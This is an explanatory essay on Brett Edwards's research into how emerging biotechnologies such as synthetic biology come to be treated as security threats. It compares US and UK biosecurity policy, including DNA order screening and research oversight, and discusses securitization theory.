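# Brett Edwards on how emerging technologies come to be treated as security threats

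## Edwards's work and the ideas it starts from

Brett Edwards is a Senior Lecturer at the University of Bath who studies biological and chemical weapons and how governments deal with new technology. He argues that a technology becomes a security problem because of politics and institutions as well as what it can do. Politics also determines which kinds of misuse get rules and which nobody takes responsibility for.

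According to his University of Bath profile, Edwards trained in both the natural and the social sciences and took a master's degree in biotechnological law and ethics. In his doctoral thesis in politics, *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology* (2014), he compared how the United States and the United Kingdom handled worries about synthetic biology, the attempt to use engineering methods to make living systems easier to design and build. He interviewed scientists and policy experts, read policy documents and went to the field's conferences. He also spent three months at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs British legislators on science.

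A later project, Biochemical Security 2030, brought scientists, universities and security services together to forecast what advances in biology and chemistry would mean for national security. The University of Bath credits the project with ten policy briefs, and a two-day conference followed at the Royal Society in London in November 2014. In the 97-page book *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology*, Edwards (2019) looked beyond national policy to the duties of inventors and the rivalry between states. He has since also covered the history of biological and chemical warfare in a podcast, *Poisons and Pestilence*, which has at least 47 episodes.

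The thesis grew out of Edwards's frustration that much of what he read as a student dealt with the ethical responsibility of the particular research team behind a controversial experiment. He wanted to know why people called some science dual use and not other science. His introduction quotes Robert Oppenheimer's recollection of the first atomic test, then complains, in effect, that such scenes focus attention on the people who were there. Institutions pay for research, set its direction and write its rules, so they bear some of the responsibility.

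Edwards started from a contrast between the United States and Britain. American officials seemed to treat the matter as one of homeland security. Some accounts presented the Bush administration's huge spending on biodefence as a response to the danger, while others said it added to the danger. The British government seemed calm by comparison. Different levels of fear may not explain the contrast, since Edwards cites several scholars who found comparable concern about bioterrorism in Europe and the United States in the five to seven years after September 2001. Expressed concern is a rough measure of fear, and findings about Europe may not hold for Britain, but the evidence was reason enough to look for an explanation in the two countries' institutions.

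### What "dual use" has meant

Research or technology is dual use if it can serve beneficial purposes and someone could also use it to cause harm. Read literally, this definition covers almost everything, including kitchen knives. Over the years, people have changed which things they apply the term to and whether they mean it as a criticism.

For a long time, technologies with both civilian and military uses were mostly not treated as security threats. Armies have always borrowed from civilian invention. Edwards mentions the first manned balloon flights of 1783, after which several militaries tried balloons for bombing and observation. Military technologies also found civilian uses, and the internet is the usual example. After the Second World War, governments encouraged these exchanges because they seemed to make good economic sense.

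In arms control, "dual use" came to mean goods with an accepted civilian purpose and a forbidden or restricted military one. The materials and equipment used in a nuclear reactor that supplies electricity can also supply a weapons programme, so a state that wants to stop the spread of bombs has to watch a legitimate trade. The standard remedy was the export licence. Towards the end of the Cold War, a number of states formed the Australia Group, an informal arrangement for coordinating export controls on materials and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons.

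The biological part of this effort rested on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that bans biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and had 190 states parties after two more joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The BWC has no system for verifying compliance. Negotiations to add one collapsed when the United States withdrew its support, as Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues (2022) recount in *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

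Controls on goods work better for nuclear material than for pathogens. Edwards reproduces a comparison by Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, that shows why. Weapons-grade nuclear material does not occur in nature, is expensive to make, and is kept at a limited number of military sites, where the amount stays the same unless someone moves it. Most pathogens occur in nature. They reproduce, which makes any inventory unreliable, and hospitals, universities and drug companies all have good reasons to keep them.

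Even so, before about 2000 governments gave much less thought to controlling civilian research itself. Under a 1985 US presidential directive, basic research was to be shared with as few restrictions as possible. Governments did restrict some research, mostly in wartime or in nuclear physics, but a biologist publishing a paper on a virus had little reason to think about export law.

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached five major US media offices and, some weeks later, the offices of two senators. Five people died. In the years that followed, the worry spread from materials and equipment to knowledge, on the reasoning that anyone can read a journal article. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describe this as a shift from technologies to research and illustrate it with an influential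 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in which the US National Research Council named seven types of experiment that deserved special concern. The Australia Group had moved in the same direction in 2002 by extending its controls to "intangible" transfers by email, telephone or fax.

A 2001 study of mousepox, a 2002 study of poliovirus and a 2005 study of the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic became the standard examples of research open to misuse. Each drew public and official attention because it might help terrorists or a state weapons programme. Citing a survey by other researchers, Edwards says that institutions around the world are publicly known to have reviewed at least a dozen experiments for potential misuse between 2001 and 2009. Two later studies of bird flu led to emergency national and international reviews.

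The letters gave new urgency to existing worries, especially in Washington. The mousepox paper had come out months earlier, and in 1996 the US Congress had passed a law that provided for a list of controlled pathogens, largely in response to a religious group's salmonella attack in 1984 and a failed anthrax attack in Japan by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Edwards also points to alarm about new infectious diseases, dissatisfaction with the BWC, the pace of the science, and a growing expectation that whoever funds research should account for its risks.

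The new meaning also shifted the burden onto researchers. In the definition that Marris and colleagues pick out as typical, dual use is an ethical dilemma for a well-meaning researcher, and the danger comes from malevolent outsiders who might steal a pathogen or copy a method. This view had annoyed Edwards. It also doesn't fit government weapons programmes, which employ their own researchers.

### Research, technology and techno-science

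Edwards distinguishes three concerns people may have about dual use, because each points to a different remedy.

One is dual-use research, meaning a particular experiment or category of experiments, such as the 1918 influenza study. If the danger lies in an experiment, it makes sense to review experiments, and the proposals Edwards describes all apply at some stage between funding and publication: assessing projects when researchers apply for grants, vetting the people who handle dangerous pathogens, securing laboratories against accident and theft, and thinking carefully before publishing.

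Dual-use technology means tools such as gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. The fear here is de-skilling, which means that as a tool gets cheaper and easier to use, a person needs less training and money to do something that once took an expert. A committee that reviews experiments will not find this problem, because no single experiment causes it. The remedy has to act on supply, by checking buyers and their orders, or by requiring licences.

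Dual-use techno-science is a harder idea. A techno-scientific field is an area in which research, technology, funding and promises about the future develop together. Edwards's example is synthetic biology. In a chapter of the 2019 book, *Synthetic Biology as a Techno-Scientific Field of Security Concern*, he characterises such fields by their hype, ambiguity, institution-building and power struggles. Concerns about a field in this sense are about where it is heading, including who pays for it, which skills it spreads and whether armies are taking an interest. The matching remedy is "upstream" governance, in which funders, scientists and officials try to anticipate trouble and steer the work before there are products to regulate.

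These categories overlap. The publication of the poliovirus study alarmed people, and the study also raised questions about what DNA suppliers could sell. But the sorting is useful because choosing an object also implicitly chooses who does the work. Research goes to a university committee, and technology goes to companies and their regulators. In practice, nobody in particular is responsible for techno-science, because no existing office has the job of monitoring the direction of a whole field.

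In *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, Edwards (2014) argues that the security concerns about synthetic biology reach well beyond the single experiments that usually get reviewed, and include trends that could weaken the whole system of guarding laboratories and materials. He concedes that many of these broader concerns are "anxieties" that do not yet amount to risks, because discussion of them is largely speculative. This concession matters because rules against speculative trends are hard to write, so an agency that sticks to experiments and DNA orders may simply be doing the part of the job it knows how to do.

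### Securitization, and what "constructed" means

Edwards draws on securitization theory, a branch of security studies, to explain how a worry turns into policy. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat and treat it as one. Most scholars start from the Copenhagen School's version, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

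On their account, a "securitizing actor" announces that something people value, such as a state, a population or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence that calls for urgent or unusual measures. The theory calls the threatened thing the "referent object". The announcement is only a move, and it succeeds when the audience that matters accepts it. The actor can then do things that ordinary politics would have blocked.

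Suppose a head teacher tells parents that the unlocked gate at the back of the school puts their children's lives at risk, and asks for a guard and daily bag searches. If the parents and the school's governors agree, the school starts searches that the same people would have dismissed a month before. If they are not persuaded, the gate goes on the caretaker's list of repairs. The gate is the same in both cases, and much depends on how well the head argues for the measures. Much also depends on what securitization scholars call "facilitating conditions", such as how far the parents trust the head or whether there has been a break-in nearby.

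Science policy develops over several years through advisory boards, funding rules and industry codes, and seldom through one speaker at one decisive meeting. Edwards reworks the theory to fit this slower kind of politics.

Edwards's approach is constructivist, meaning that he studies how people come to see something as a threat and what they do as a result. An older style of security scholarship would instead count a hostile state's missiles and ask how dangerous they were. Edwards does not use "constructed" to mean "made up". He sides with mainstream constructivists, who keep ordinary standards such as accuracy and falsifiability, and rejects the post-structuralist theory of knowledge, which gives them up.

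In a footnote in the thesis, Edwards follows the security scholar Rita Floyd in separating "brute" threats from constructed ones. His examples of brute problems are the millennium bug, which disappeared in the first days of January 2000, and rinderpest, a cattle disease that has been eradicated. In such cases the causes and effects are easy to see, and everyone can tell when the problem is over. This is much harder to tell with a complex risk. The issue may drop off the agenda because officials believe someone has dealt with it, or because the people pushing it got tired, even though the danger has not changed.

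The five deaths from the anthrax letters were a fact, but the attack did not dictate which threat policymakers would emphasise. Investigators eventually traced the spores to a US defence laboratory, yet a good deal of the policy attention after 2001 went to the prospect of terrorists synthesising or modifying pathogens themselves. The tracing took years, so early policy could hardly have waited for it, and tighter rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens made sense whether the main danger was terrorists or government laboratories. But the same attack could also have made the safety and purpose of governments' own biodefence work a top priority, and a constructivist would ask why it mostly did not.

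## The argument that institutions decide which misuse counts as a threat

The version below is a reconstruction of Edwards's argument from his thesis and his 2014 article on synthetic biology. He never sets it out as a numbered list himself.

1. People can imagine a misuse for almost any science.
2. Governments, funders and scientists take up only some fields, and only some misuse scenarios within them. (A misuse scenario is an account of who might use a technology to do harm, how, and with what result.)
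3. Which ones they take up depends on institutions, funding and the tools officials already have, as well as on technical facts.
4. Their choice fixes what gets governed and what gets ignored, so anyone who wants to govern a technology well has to examine the institutions too.

### Four policy domains

A policy domain is a set of institutions with its own habits, language and preferred tools. Edwards adapts the idea from Fidler and Gostin, who studied how American public health and national security officials came to share the problem of infectious disease. He identifies four domains for dual use.

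The domain of new and emerging science and technology consists of ethics commissions, campaign groups and the social scientists attached to research programmes. The Human Genome Project, for instance, set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. People in this domain try to think ahead, but they need others to act on what they say.

Biosafety officials try to stop organisms escaping and to protect laboratory staff. In Britain they work for the Health and Safety Executive, a regulator with legal powers. In the United States, an institution that wants funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has to set up a local committee of at least five people, including two outsiders. Private laboratories without NIH funding have no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines.

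Anti-terrorism officials work with criminal law, lists of controlled pathogens and checks on the people who handle them. Public health officials watch for outbreaks and treat the sick, whatever the cause. In the United States, public health work also includes a large biodefence research effort. Edwards found no comparable push for such research in Britain.

Suppose a town college starts an evening class in lock-picking, which could help burglars as well as people who lose their keys. The police and the college's safety officer would both say they are worried about burglary. The police are looking for a dishonest student, so they want to know who has signed up and ask for background checks. The safety officer is looking for a missing tool, so the officer wants to know where the picks go at night and asks for a locked cupboard and a sign-out sheet.

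### How a worry becomes a policy

Edwards borrows a model from the political scientist John Kingdon to explain why a policy appears when it does. Kingdon describes policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, people notice an issue and try to persuade others that it needs attention, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions that they consider feasible and can persuade their superiors to accept. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure groups. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a favourite measure can get it adopted.

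A month before a council election, the local paper reports a burglary in which nobody broke a lock. The college's safety officer has had a draft sign-out sheet in a drawer since a chisel went missing two years ago, and in most other months it would have stayed there.

Kingdon designed the model to explain how issues get onto an agenda. Edwards wants to follow them further, so he combines Kingdon's model with an older one that divides policymaking into stages, from spotting a problem to evaluating the result. Critics object that the streams are less separate than Kingdon suggests. Edwards largely agrees, and studies the points where they interact. For example, when American politicians voted more money for biodefence, specialists began to consider projects they would not have considered before.

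He then separates two kinds of politics. In primary politics, people decide who will make policy on a security issue and by what rules. In secondary politics, they then develop and carry out particular policies. If the town council votes that the college should handle the matter and consult the police, that is primary politics. The later argument over whether students must show photo ID to borrow a pick is secondary. The vote matters more than it seems to because it lets the safety officer write the rules, and the safety officer's rules are about tools.

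In a crisis, a small group may do the primary politics in private, so its membership matters a good deal. Edwards notes that many nuclear physicists took part in American decisions about the misuse of biology just after the 2001 attacks. It would not be surprising if their training with uranium led them to look first for materials to count and lock up.

The people in the room may also reason in different ways. Edwards uses "scenario heuristics" for reasoning that starts from imagined misuse, often from what is possible rather than probable. A detective uses one when he says that a gang could enrol one member, who would then teach the rest, though nobody can say how likely such a gang is. Edwards uses "pre-existing governance rationalities" for reasoning that defines the problem by what present oversight systems can cover. The safety officer reasons this way by pointing out only that the college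 can keep track of its picks.

Once the sign-out sheet becomes the policy, people stop discussing the gang. They also stop discussing the respectable landlord who signs every form and returns every pick, but takes the class so that he can let himself into his tenants' flats.

Either habit can mislead. Edwards cites Kathleen Vogel, who argued that group dynamics among intelligence analysts led them to overrate bioterrorism threats. Officials who reason only from coverage make the opposite mistake, and can overlook a danger because no one is responsible for it.

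### What is left of securitization

In the Copenhagen School's version of securitization, a successful speaker moves an issue out of normal politics and into emergency politics. Edwards rejects this sharp division because it leads analysts to look for dramatic moments, even though many people shape most policies. For example, an official might win everyone's agreement to a tough measure, and the people who must carry it out might then persuade the official to soften it. If securitization succeeds only when one actor gets exactly what they want, almost nothing in a modern democracy will qualify. Even measures that look draconian come out of existing offices and laws, and the people who propose them may have sensible reasons.

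This is a good reason to drop the line, but without it scholars lose a way to distinguish security politics from ordinary policy. Other writers still rely on it. In a 2026 commentary for ORF Middle East, Lakshmy Ramakrishnan warns that treating biotechnology as a security matter can prompt "exceptional policy measures", and compares it with the American sanctions and semiconductor export restrictions aimed at the Chinese company Huawei, a case that the older theory fits rather well.

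Edwards keeps a set of questions from securitization theory about who invokes security, what they want from it and what happens afterwards. These questions help show that the threat of exceptional action can change behaviour even when nobody takes the action, which a search for emergency measures would miss. In the United States, he found, the prospect of federal regulation pushed scientists and DNA suppliers to work on their own safeguards, although the sweeping controls they feared never arrived. In Britain, few people took the prospect seriously, and there was much less argument. Still, Edwards bases most of his explanation on Kingdon's model and the four domains, and uses securitization theory mainly for its questions.

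### Do falling technical barriers explain it better?

Few would dispute that people can imagine a misuse for almost any science. One British synthetic biologist told Edwards that "anything could be dual-use", and an amateur biologist joked that even research on chicken soup and the immune system might qualify. Lewis (2016) writes in *Biotechnology* that every new treatment is also a potential weapon. That is too strong if taken literally, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people can imagine far more misuse than any government could act on.

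There is also decent evidence that officials act on some misuse scenarios and not others. Edwards lists five scenarios discussed in both countries: terrorists making a controlled pathogen, a careless scientist letting one escape, criminals producing drugs such as LSD, a student prank that causes panic, and a covert state weapons programme. The terrorist scenario led to new checks on DNA orders. Neither country had any significant, publicly known domestic policy process for the state programme scenario.

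The evidence about whole fields is weaker. Edwards chose to study synthetic biology because it drew much more attention than fields such as nano-biotechnology. His study cannot show why other fields drew less attention, because he did not compare synthetic biology with a neglected field.

The most serious rival explanation is that the technology itself drives the concern. Lentzos (2016), in *Biology’s Misuse Potential*, argues that advances in bioscience are significantly eroding the technological barriers to acquiring and using biological weapons. She considers research on potentially pandemic pathogens, synthetic biology and neurobiology especially open to misuse. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course page *Scientific advances and the bioweapons threat* attributes the same judgement to the global network of science academies. It adds that biological skills are spreading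 around the world and that amateurs have better access to equipment. On this view, officials worry about biology because it is getting easier to misuse, and institutions explain little of that worry.

Edwards accepts a fair amount of this. He counts technical developments among the causes of security concern, and people began to worry about mail-order DNA only once companies sold it. Falling barriers may well explain why concern about biology rose in general, but they are worse at explaining which misuse gets a policy. A state has more money and expertise than a terrorist group, so if capability set the priorities, state programmes should be near the top. A domestic regulator might reply that states are a matter for the Biological Weapons Convention. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it explains the priorities by how institutions divide the work, not by who is most capable of misuse.

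Not all the barriers are technical. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017) also describes a changing social context that makes biological weapons easier to develop and use, and puts the shifting geopolitical environment first.

Edwards's distinction between "brute" and constructed problems helps to locate the disagreement. For a brute problem such as the millennium bug, a technical account is nearly enough. Biological misuse is mostly different, because attacks are rare and depend on what people intend. But part of it is close to a brute problem. Researchers have built poliovirus from DNA sequences they ordered by post, and that is a fact however it is framed. Framing can instead shape judgments about whether terrorists would try the same thing, whether they would succeed, and whether that possibility deserves more attention than a government laboratory. The argument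 would therefore be false without the words "as well as technical facts".

### What would count against the argument

Edwards says that a good theory should be falsifiable. By that standard, the claim that institutions explain the choices that technical facts leave open is more useful than the claim that they have some influence, which is too weak to falsify. The stronger claim would be in doubt if official attention rose and fell with technical change no matter who was in charge, or if officials regularly took up threats for which they had no office, budget or tool.

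The evidence from the United States and Britain is mixed. Edwards expected American anti-terrorism and biodefence politics to make a large difference to synthetic biology, and was somewhat surprised to find that they mattered less. A sceptic could say that if such different political systems ended up with rather similar policies, perhaps the technology was responsible rather than institutions. Edwards's explanation is that both countries relied on their biosafety systems to decide what the problem was. He also warns that British debates borrowed from American ones, so the two cases are not independent and comparing them can't settle the question.

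Explaining events after the fact poses a further difficulty. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed that the government oversee the trade in synthetic DNA. The anthrax letters were recent, Church was widely respected and the plan was ready, so a policy window seemed open. Yet the US government took no concrete action until 2007. Edwards plausibly attributes the delay to divisions among scientists and the slowness of federal bodies. But if the government had adopted the plan, he could have used the same model to explain that too.

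A harder test would be to predict, from an agency's legal powers and budget, which scenarios about a new technology it will adopt, and then check whether the prediction holds. Edwards describes his study as exploratory and doesn't attempt this. Until someone does, the argument is better supported as a way of finding neglected problems than as a theory that predicts policy.

### Anxieties and risks

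Even if institutions decide which misuse counts as a threat, they may decide well. An agency may ignore a scenario because it is far-fetched. So the argument that governing well requires examining the institutions has to show that officials ignore some misuse that matters, not just that they ignore some.

Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout, in *From cases to capacity*, give one reason to think that institutions decide which misuse counts as a threat. They find that treating dual use as a researcher's dilemma is useful for teaching but less useful for thinking about governance, because it leaves aside where whole lines of research are heading. Williams-Jones (2026) makes a related criticism of bioethics in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, arguing that a focus on researchers' intentions captures only a narrow part of responsibility.

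Yet many of the neglected concerns are the speculative ones that Edwards, in *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology*, calls anxieties, though he doesn't mean that they are foolish. Before an office can treat something as a risk, it needs a way to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Following the risk scholar Ortwin Renn, Edwards gives three reasons why this is hard for dual use. The causes are complex, because many things could intervene between a discovery and an attack. There is too little data for a convincing estimate. And people disagree about values, such as how much scientific freedom to give up for security.

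Suppliers of synthetic DNA avoided much of this because they can compare an order with the genetic sequences of controlled pathogens. People broadly accept this comparison as a measure, though they still argue over the details. There is no such measure for deciding whether an experiment is too dangerous to run, so the decision still depends on disputed expert judgement. The danger from biology getting easier for people with little training is even harder to assess.

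Whether a worry counts as a risk depends partly on whether anyone has built a way to measure it. A broad trend can go unmeasured because measuring it is nobody's job. Discussion of the trend then stays speculative, and the lack of data becomes a reason not to give anyone the job. Edwards complains that neither country had paid for a proper nationwide study of how laboratories and universities handle dual-use problems in practice.

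Some fears about technology should not be treated as security threats. In the thesis, Edwards recalls the fears that the first nuclear tests could set fire to the sky and that tiny self-copying machines could smother the world. In the article, he says that people can imagine misuse without limit, and he asks only that institutions get better at dealing with the "less whimsical" concerns. He doesn't say how to tell which ones those are, and an official with a limited budget would need to know.

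## How synthetic biology became a security concern in the United States and the United Kingdom

Edwards followed the security debate over synthetic biology from 2003 to 2012. He compared the United States and the United Kingdom because the debate turned out differently in each, which could help show why. For each country, he reconstructed who proposed a measure, who adopted it and where it stalled. He recorded his interviews but kept them anonymous so that people would speak freely. Since readers can't check anonymous interviews, he tried to support them with public evidence.

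The study covers only two countries, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and its interviews had gaps. One publicly funded scientist, who had recently co-written a paper on dual use because a grant required it, said the issue had "all been dealt with" in 2006 and ended the conversation. A scientist linked to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a leading laboratory in the field, agreed to talk but not to be recorded, saying that he liked having his job. Interviewees also tended to discuss only the part of the subject they knew, usually terrorists rather than states. The study therefore covers the public argument well but provides little insight into anything governments were doing in secret.

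### Why synthetic biology drew the attention

Nano-biotechnology, which combines biology with engineering at the scale of molecules, developed in the same years as synthetic biology. It attracted far less worry about weapons, even though its researchers had similar aims and some also depended on synthetic DNA.

In *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology*, Edwards attributes much of this concern to research funders. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation agreed to pay for SynBERC, the first major publicly funded centre for synthetic biology, on condition that it also studied the field's effects on society, with terrorism particularly in mind. The centre's ethics programme became the first large one explicitly instructed to consider biological weapons. The foundation seems to have taken this requirement seriously. When the anthropologist Paul Rabinow had to give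 up leadership of the programme in 2010, after disputes about its purpose, the foundation's stated reason was that the programme had paid too little attention to "biorisks".

The thesis puts more weight on particular people. George Church, Craig Venter and Drew Endy had all taken part in high-level discussions about making viruses from synthetic DNA, and they brought the security concern with them when they helped to found synthetic biology. The concern also arose when enthusiasts were making their largest promises about the field, and it is easy to imagine someone misusing a technology that is supposed to change everything.

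The two explanations are compatible. The foundation imposed its condition because people were already worried, so the condition can't have caused the worry in the first place. It better explains why the subject stayed on the agenda after alarm about the anthrax letters had faded.

Concern about misuse spread from the United States to Europe. In 2005, a group of experts advising the European Commission spent the largest part of its discussion of synthetic biology's risks on misuse, although Europe barely had a synthetic biology community yet. The scenarios it discussed came from the United States, and a 2008 report for Britain's main funder of biological research repeated them. Edwards thinks the issue probably would not have come up in Europe at that point without the American example.

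The British funder then paid for seven research networks. In his article, Edwards treats engagement with misuse as a condition of funding in both countries, but in his thesis he describes the British condition as a general requirement to engage with ethical, legal and social issues. Scientists could meet that requirement without considering misuse. When Edwards and his supervisor, Alexander Kelle, reviewed the networks' activities, they found very little about dual use.

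### How screening DNA orders became policy

After Church's 2004 plan for government oversight of the DNA trade was not adopted, scientists turned to a milder option, having DNA companies check their own customers and orders. In November 2005 *New Scientist* warned that terrorists might buy from these companies. Three days later the magazine reported that Endy's laboratory would deal only with suppliers that were open about how they screened.

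Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to turn Endy's promise into a rule for the whole field. He and his colleagues interviewed scientists and drafted resolutions for a vote at the field's second international conference, in 2006. One resolution would have committed academics, after a set date, to stop buying from companies without proper screening. The organisers withdrew the vote at the last moment. Some wanted more time, others feared a split, and campaigners led by the ETC Group had attacked the exercise as undemocratic.

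Meanwhile, the US government was advised by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which dates from 2004. The board had up to 25 voting members, no full-time staff and a budget of about $540,000 a year. In 2006 it recommended common standards for screening and asked the government to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened. Its working group also considered tracking researchers and monitoring equipment sales, but rejected such measures as unworkable, ineffective or too great a burden on science. Edwards doubts that the members took the stricter options very seriously. A White House official later told them that the administration did not have regulation in mind.

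The companies moved faster than the government, partly out of public spirit and partly out of self-interest. Some may have been breaking the law on controlled pathogens because they did not know what they were shipping. They also wanted a say in any future rules, and hoped that customers and funders would favour firms that screened. A consortium with several American members published a proposal in 2007, then faded away for lack of money.

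A handful of European companies did better with far fewer resources. Their Industry Association of Synthetic Biology ran on up to €10,000 a year and the spare time of five or six people. It invited outsiders to a workshop in Munich in 2008 and wanted a human expert to take part in screening, which some larger suppliers thought slow and expensive. Two companies, one German and one American, responded with a rival plan that failed within weeks. They then joined other large suppliers in a second plan, with requirements for companies that closely resembled the European ones. By then American policymakers were judging any proposal against the European association's work.

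Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010, led by the Department of Health and Human Services rather than the Department of Homeland Security. Critics in the arms control community complained that it covered too few kinds of order and set a lower standard than companies were already meeting. By one estimate, companies with about 80 per cent of the world's capacity had adopted an industry standard by 2009. But Edwards knew of no independent public study of whether they were following the standards after the federal guidance came out.

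The British government did much less. After a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address in 2006, officials from several departments met. They concentrated on what small terrorist groups could do at the time, relied on existing safety systems, and asked organisations to tell the government if anything important changed. The Ministry of Defence agreed to look into the field but never did. British scientists often told Edwards that they chose suppliers that were cheap and reliable, regardless of their security policies.

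Both governments have since gone further. A 2024 US framework made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. British guidance from October 2024 sets out how suppliers and customers should screen, but it is voluntary.

Screening succeeded where other ideas failed partly because it was cheap and narrow, and there was an obvious industry to do it. Edwards describes American policy as led more by solutions than by problems. Hamilton, in *Governing through risk*, a sociology thesis on the same American history, also finds that officials and experts mainly looked for practical solutions, but is less inclined than Edwards to see uncertainty as an obstacle. In Hamilton's account, people respond to uncertainty by finding more inventive ways to act. Screening supports that view, since companies found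 something they could check even though nobody could say how likely an attack was.

### The Sloan report and local review

The most substantial public study of the field's security problems in this period was *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance* (2007), usually called the Sloan report after the foundation that paid for it. A panel of twelve experts worked on it for twenty months, drawing on six commissioned papers and three invitation-only meetings.

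When considering research oversight, the panel assumed that the scientist in charge of a project, supported by the institution's biosafety committee, is best placed to spot its dangers. This is sensible for many purposes, because the scientist knows the experiment and the committee already exists. But the panel did not address broader trends, which a committee reviewing one project at a time can miss, or what a foreign government might do with the results, which the committee cannot judge.

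Edwards argues that this assumption was self-confirming. The Sloan panel had taken it from the NSABB, which wanted local committees to review research for possible misuse. The NSABB's working group on synthetic biology then drew on the Sloan panel's expertise and reported in 2010 that the board's approach could deal with the field's current security concerns. Both groups had looked mainly for problems that local review could catch, so they were unlikely to notice any that it would miss.

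The working group noticed that engineers without biological training were entering the field, that amateurs were taking an interest, and that work was moving into companies not covered by federal safety guidelines. It recommended outreach, some form of local review for these newcomers, and a federal effort to monitor the technology. Federal monitoring could have detected broader trends, but it needed money and an agency willing to run it.

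Even the narrow version took five years to become policy. The NSABB proposed its system for reviewing research in 2007, but the US government didn't adopt a federal review policy until 2012, after the uproar over the bird flu experiments. The decisive push came from this virology research, although people had been discussing the risks of synthetic biology for years.

### What happened to the worry about states

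The earliest document Edwards found on the misuse of synthetic biology was published in 2003 by the Sunshine Project, a small group of concerned scientists. It was mainly about the harm that government spending on biodefence could do to arms control, rather than about terrorists. Research meant to protect a country from biological weapons can look to its rivals like preparation for making them, and they may respond in kind.

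The concern that states might misuse synthetic biology largely dropped out of American discussion of the field. A presidential bioethics commission that reported on synthetic biology in 2010 discussed bioterrorism but not state programmes, and did not suggest the Biological Weapons Convention as a forum for addressing the field's misuse. In Europe, according to *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology*, state misuse received substantial attention only later, for example in a 2012 report from a United Nations research institute.

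American and British officials knew that synthetic biology mattered to states and discussed the danger abroad, but they left it out of domestic policy. Their diplomats had been mentioning the technology in papers for meetings of the convention since 2006. Military interest was also public. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a $30 million investment in 2011, and the British defence laboratory funded the field too.

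Edwards doesn't accuse either government of weapons work, and says that most of the known military projects would not have worried anyone in the debate. They concerned ordinary military materials, medicine and basic tools. He worries that, in the long term, early spending could lead to research closer to the treaty's limits, or simply make other governments less confident that everyone is keeping to the ban. A domestic office would find it difficult to regulate that loss of confidence, but it could at least consider how its own country's research looks to other governments.

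### Two countries with the same fears

The same five misuse scenarios were circulating in both countries, but the two governments acted differently. The table shows what each had done by 2012, according to the thesis.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice on misuse | A permanent board, the NSABB | No equivalent board |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Voluntary federal guidance, after companies had written standards | One publicly known meeting between departments |
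| Safety rules for modified organisms | Officials extended the guidelines to cover synthetic DNA explicitly | Officials thought existing rules were enough |
| Security agencies | The FBI worked with synthetic biologists and amateurs | The counter-terrorism office was considering education for scientists |
| State weapons programmes | No significant public policy process | No significant public policy process |

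Some of these differences may come from the two countries' institutions, and some from the size of their synthetic biology sectors. Edwards cites estimates that the US government put about $430 million into synthetic biology between 2005 and 2010, and the British government between £20 million and £53 million. The United States had more than twenty companies making genes to order, while Britain had only a handful, so the British government may have had less reason to write guidance for the industry.

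People debating such rules usually describe a choice between "top-down" control by the state and "bottom-up" self-government by scientists. Edwards calls this a crude description, and the case of DNA screening supports him. Scientists threatened to take their business elsewhere, companies wrote the standards, and federal advisers and health officials produced guidance that drew on both. Governments also influenced the result by doing nothing. The European association badly needed official support, but some departments instead cited its work as a reason they didn't have to act.

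The crude description still affects how people behave. Someone who wants colleagues to adopt a voluntary code has a reason to exaggerate the threat of regulation, and scientific bodies have a reason to make regulation sound worse than it would be. Edwards goes further in his 2019 book, arguing that fields such as synthetic biology help shape national approaches to security as well as being subject to them. Screening is a plausible example, because it made private companies responsible for a security check and may have set a pattern for other suppliers.

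### Imagination, skill and the German comparison

In *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology*, Edwards worries that institutions had fallen far behind the dangers people imagined. After more than a decade of discussion, governments had managed only a few narrow measures, and those took great effort. He says he is not predicting an imminent threat.

Fears about synthetic biology may also have exceeded what the science could do. In February 2014, synthetic biologists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists met at King's College London to discuss whether these fears were realistic. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, report that participants disagreed about how much engineering methods would reduce the need for skill. Some noted that past state weapons programmes had struggled because much laboratory knowledge is tacit,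 meaning that people learn it through practice and can't get it from papers alone. Others thought that engineering would eventually make tacit knowledge irrelevant. They broadly agreed that synthetic biology had not yet turned biology into an engineering discipline.

Jefferson and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from the word "de-skilling", which people often take to mean that anyone will soon be able to do the work. In other kinds of engineering, standard parts and machines make some steps easier, but the work as a whole still needs specialists, equipment and organisation. They also note that each group in the debate had something to gain. Scientists attract support by promising a revolution, security experts by stressing the threat, and social scientists by insisting that the issue is more complicated.

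This was a judgement about the science of 2014, but it weakens the case for treating every gap in oversight as a failure. If dangerous work still needs teams and equipment, a lone amateur is a less convincing threat than a government with laboratories and money. That makes the attention to terrorists and the neglect of states look odder.

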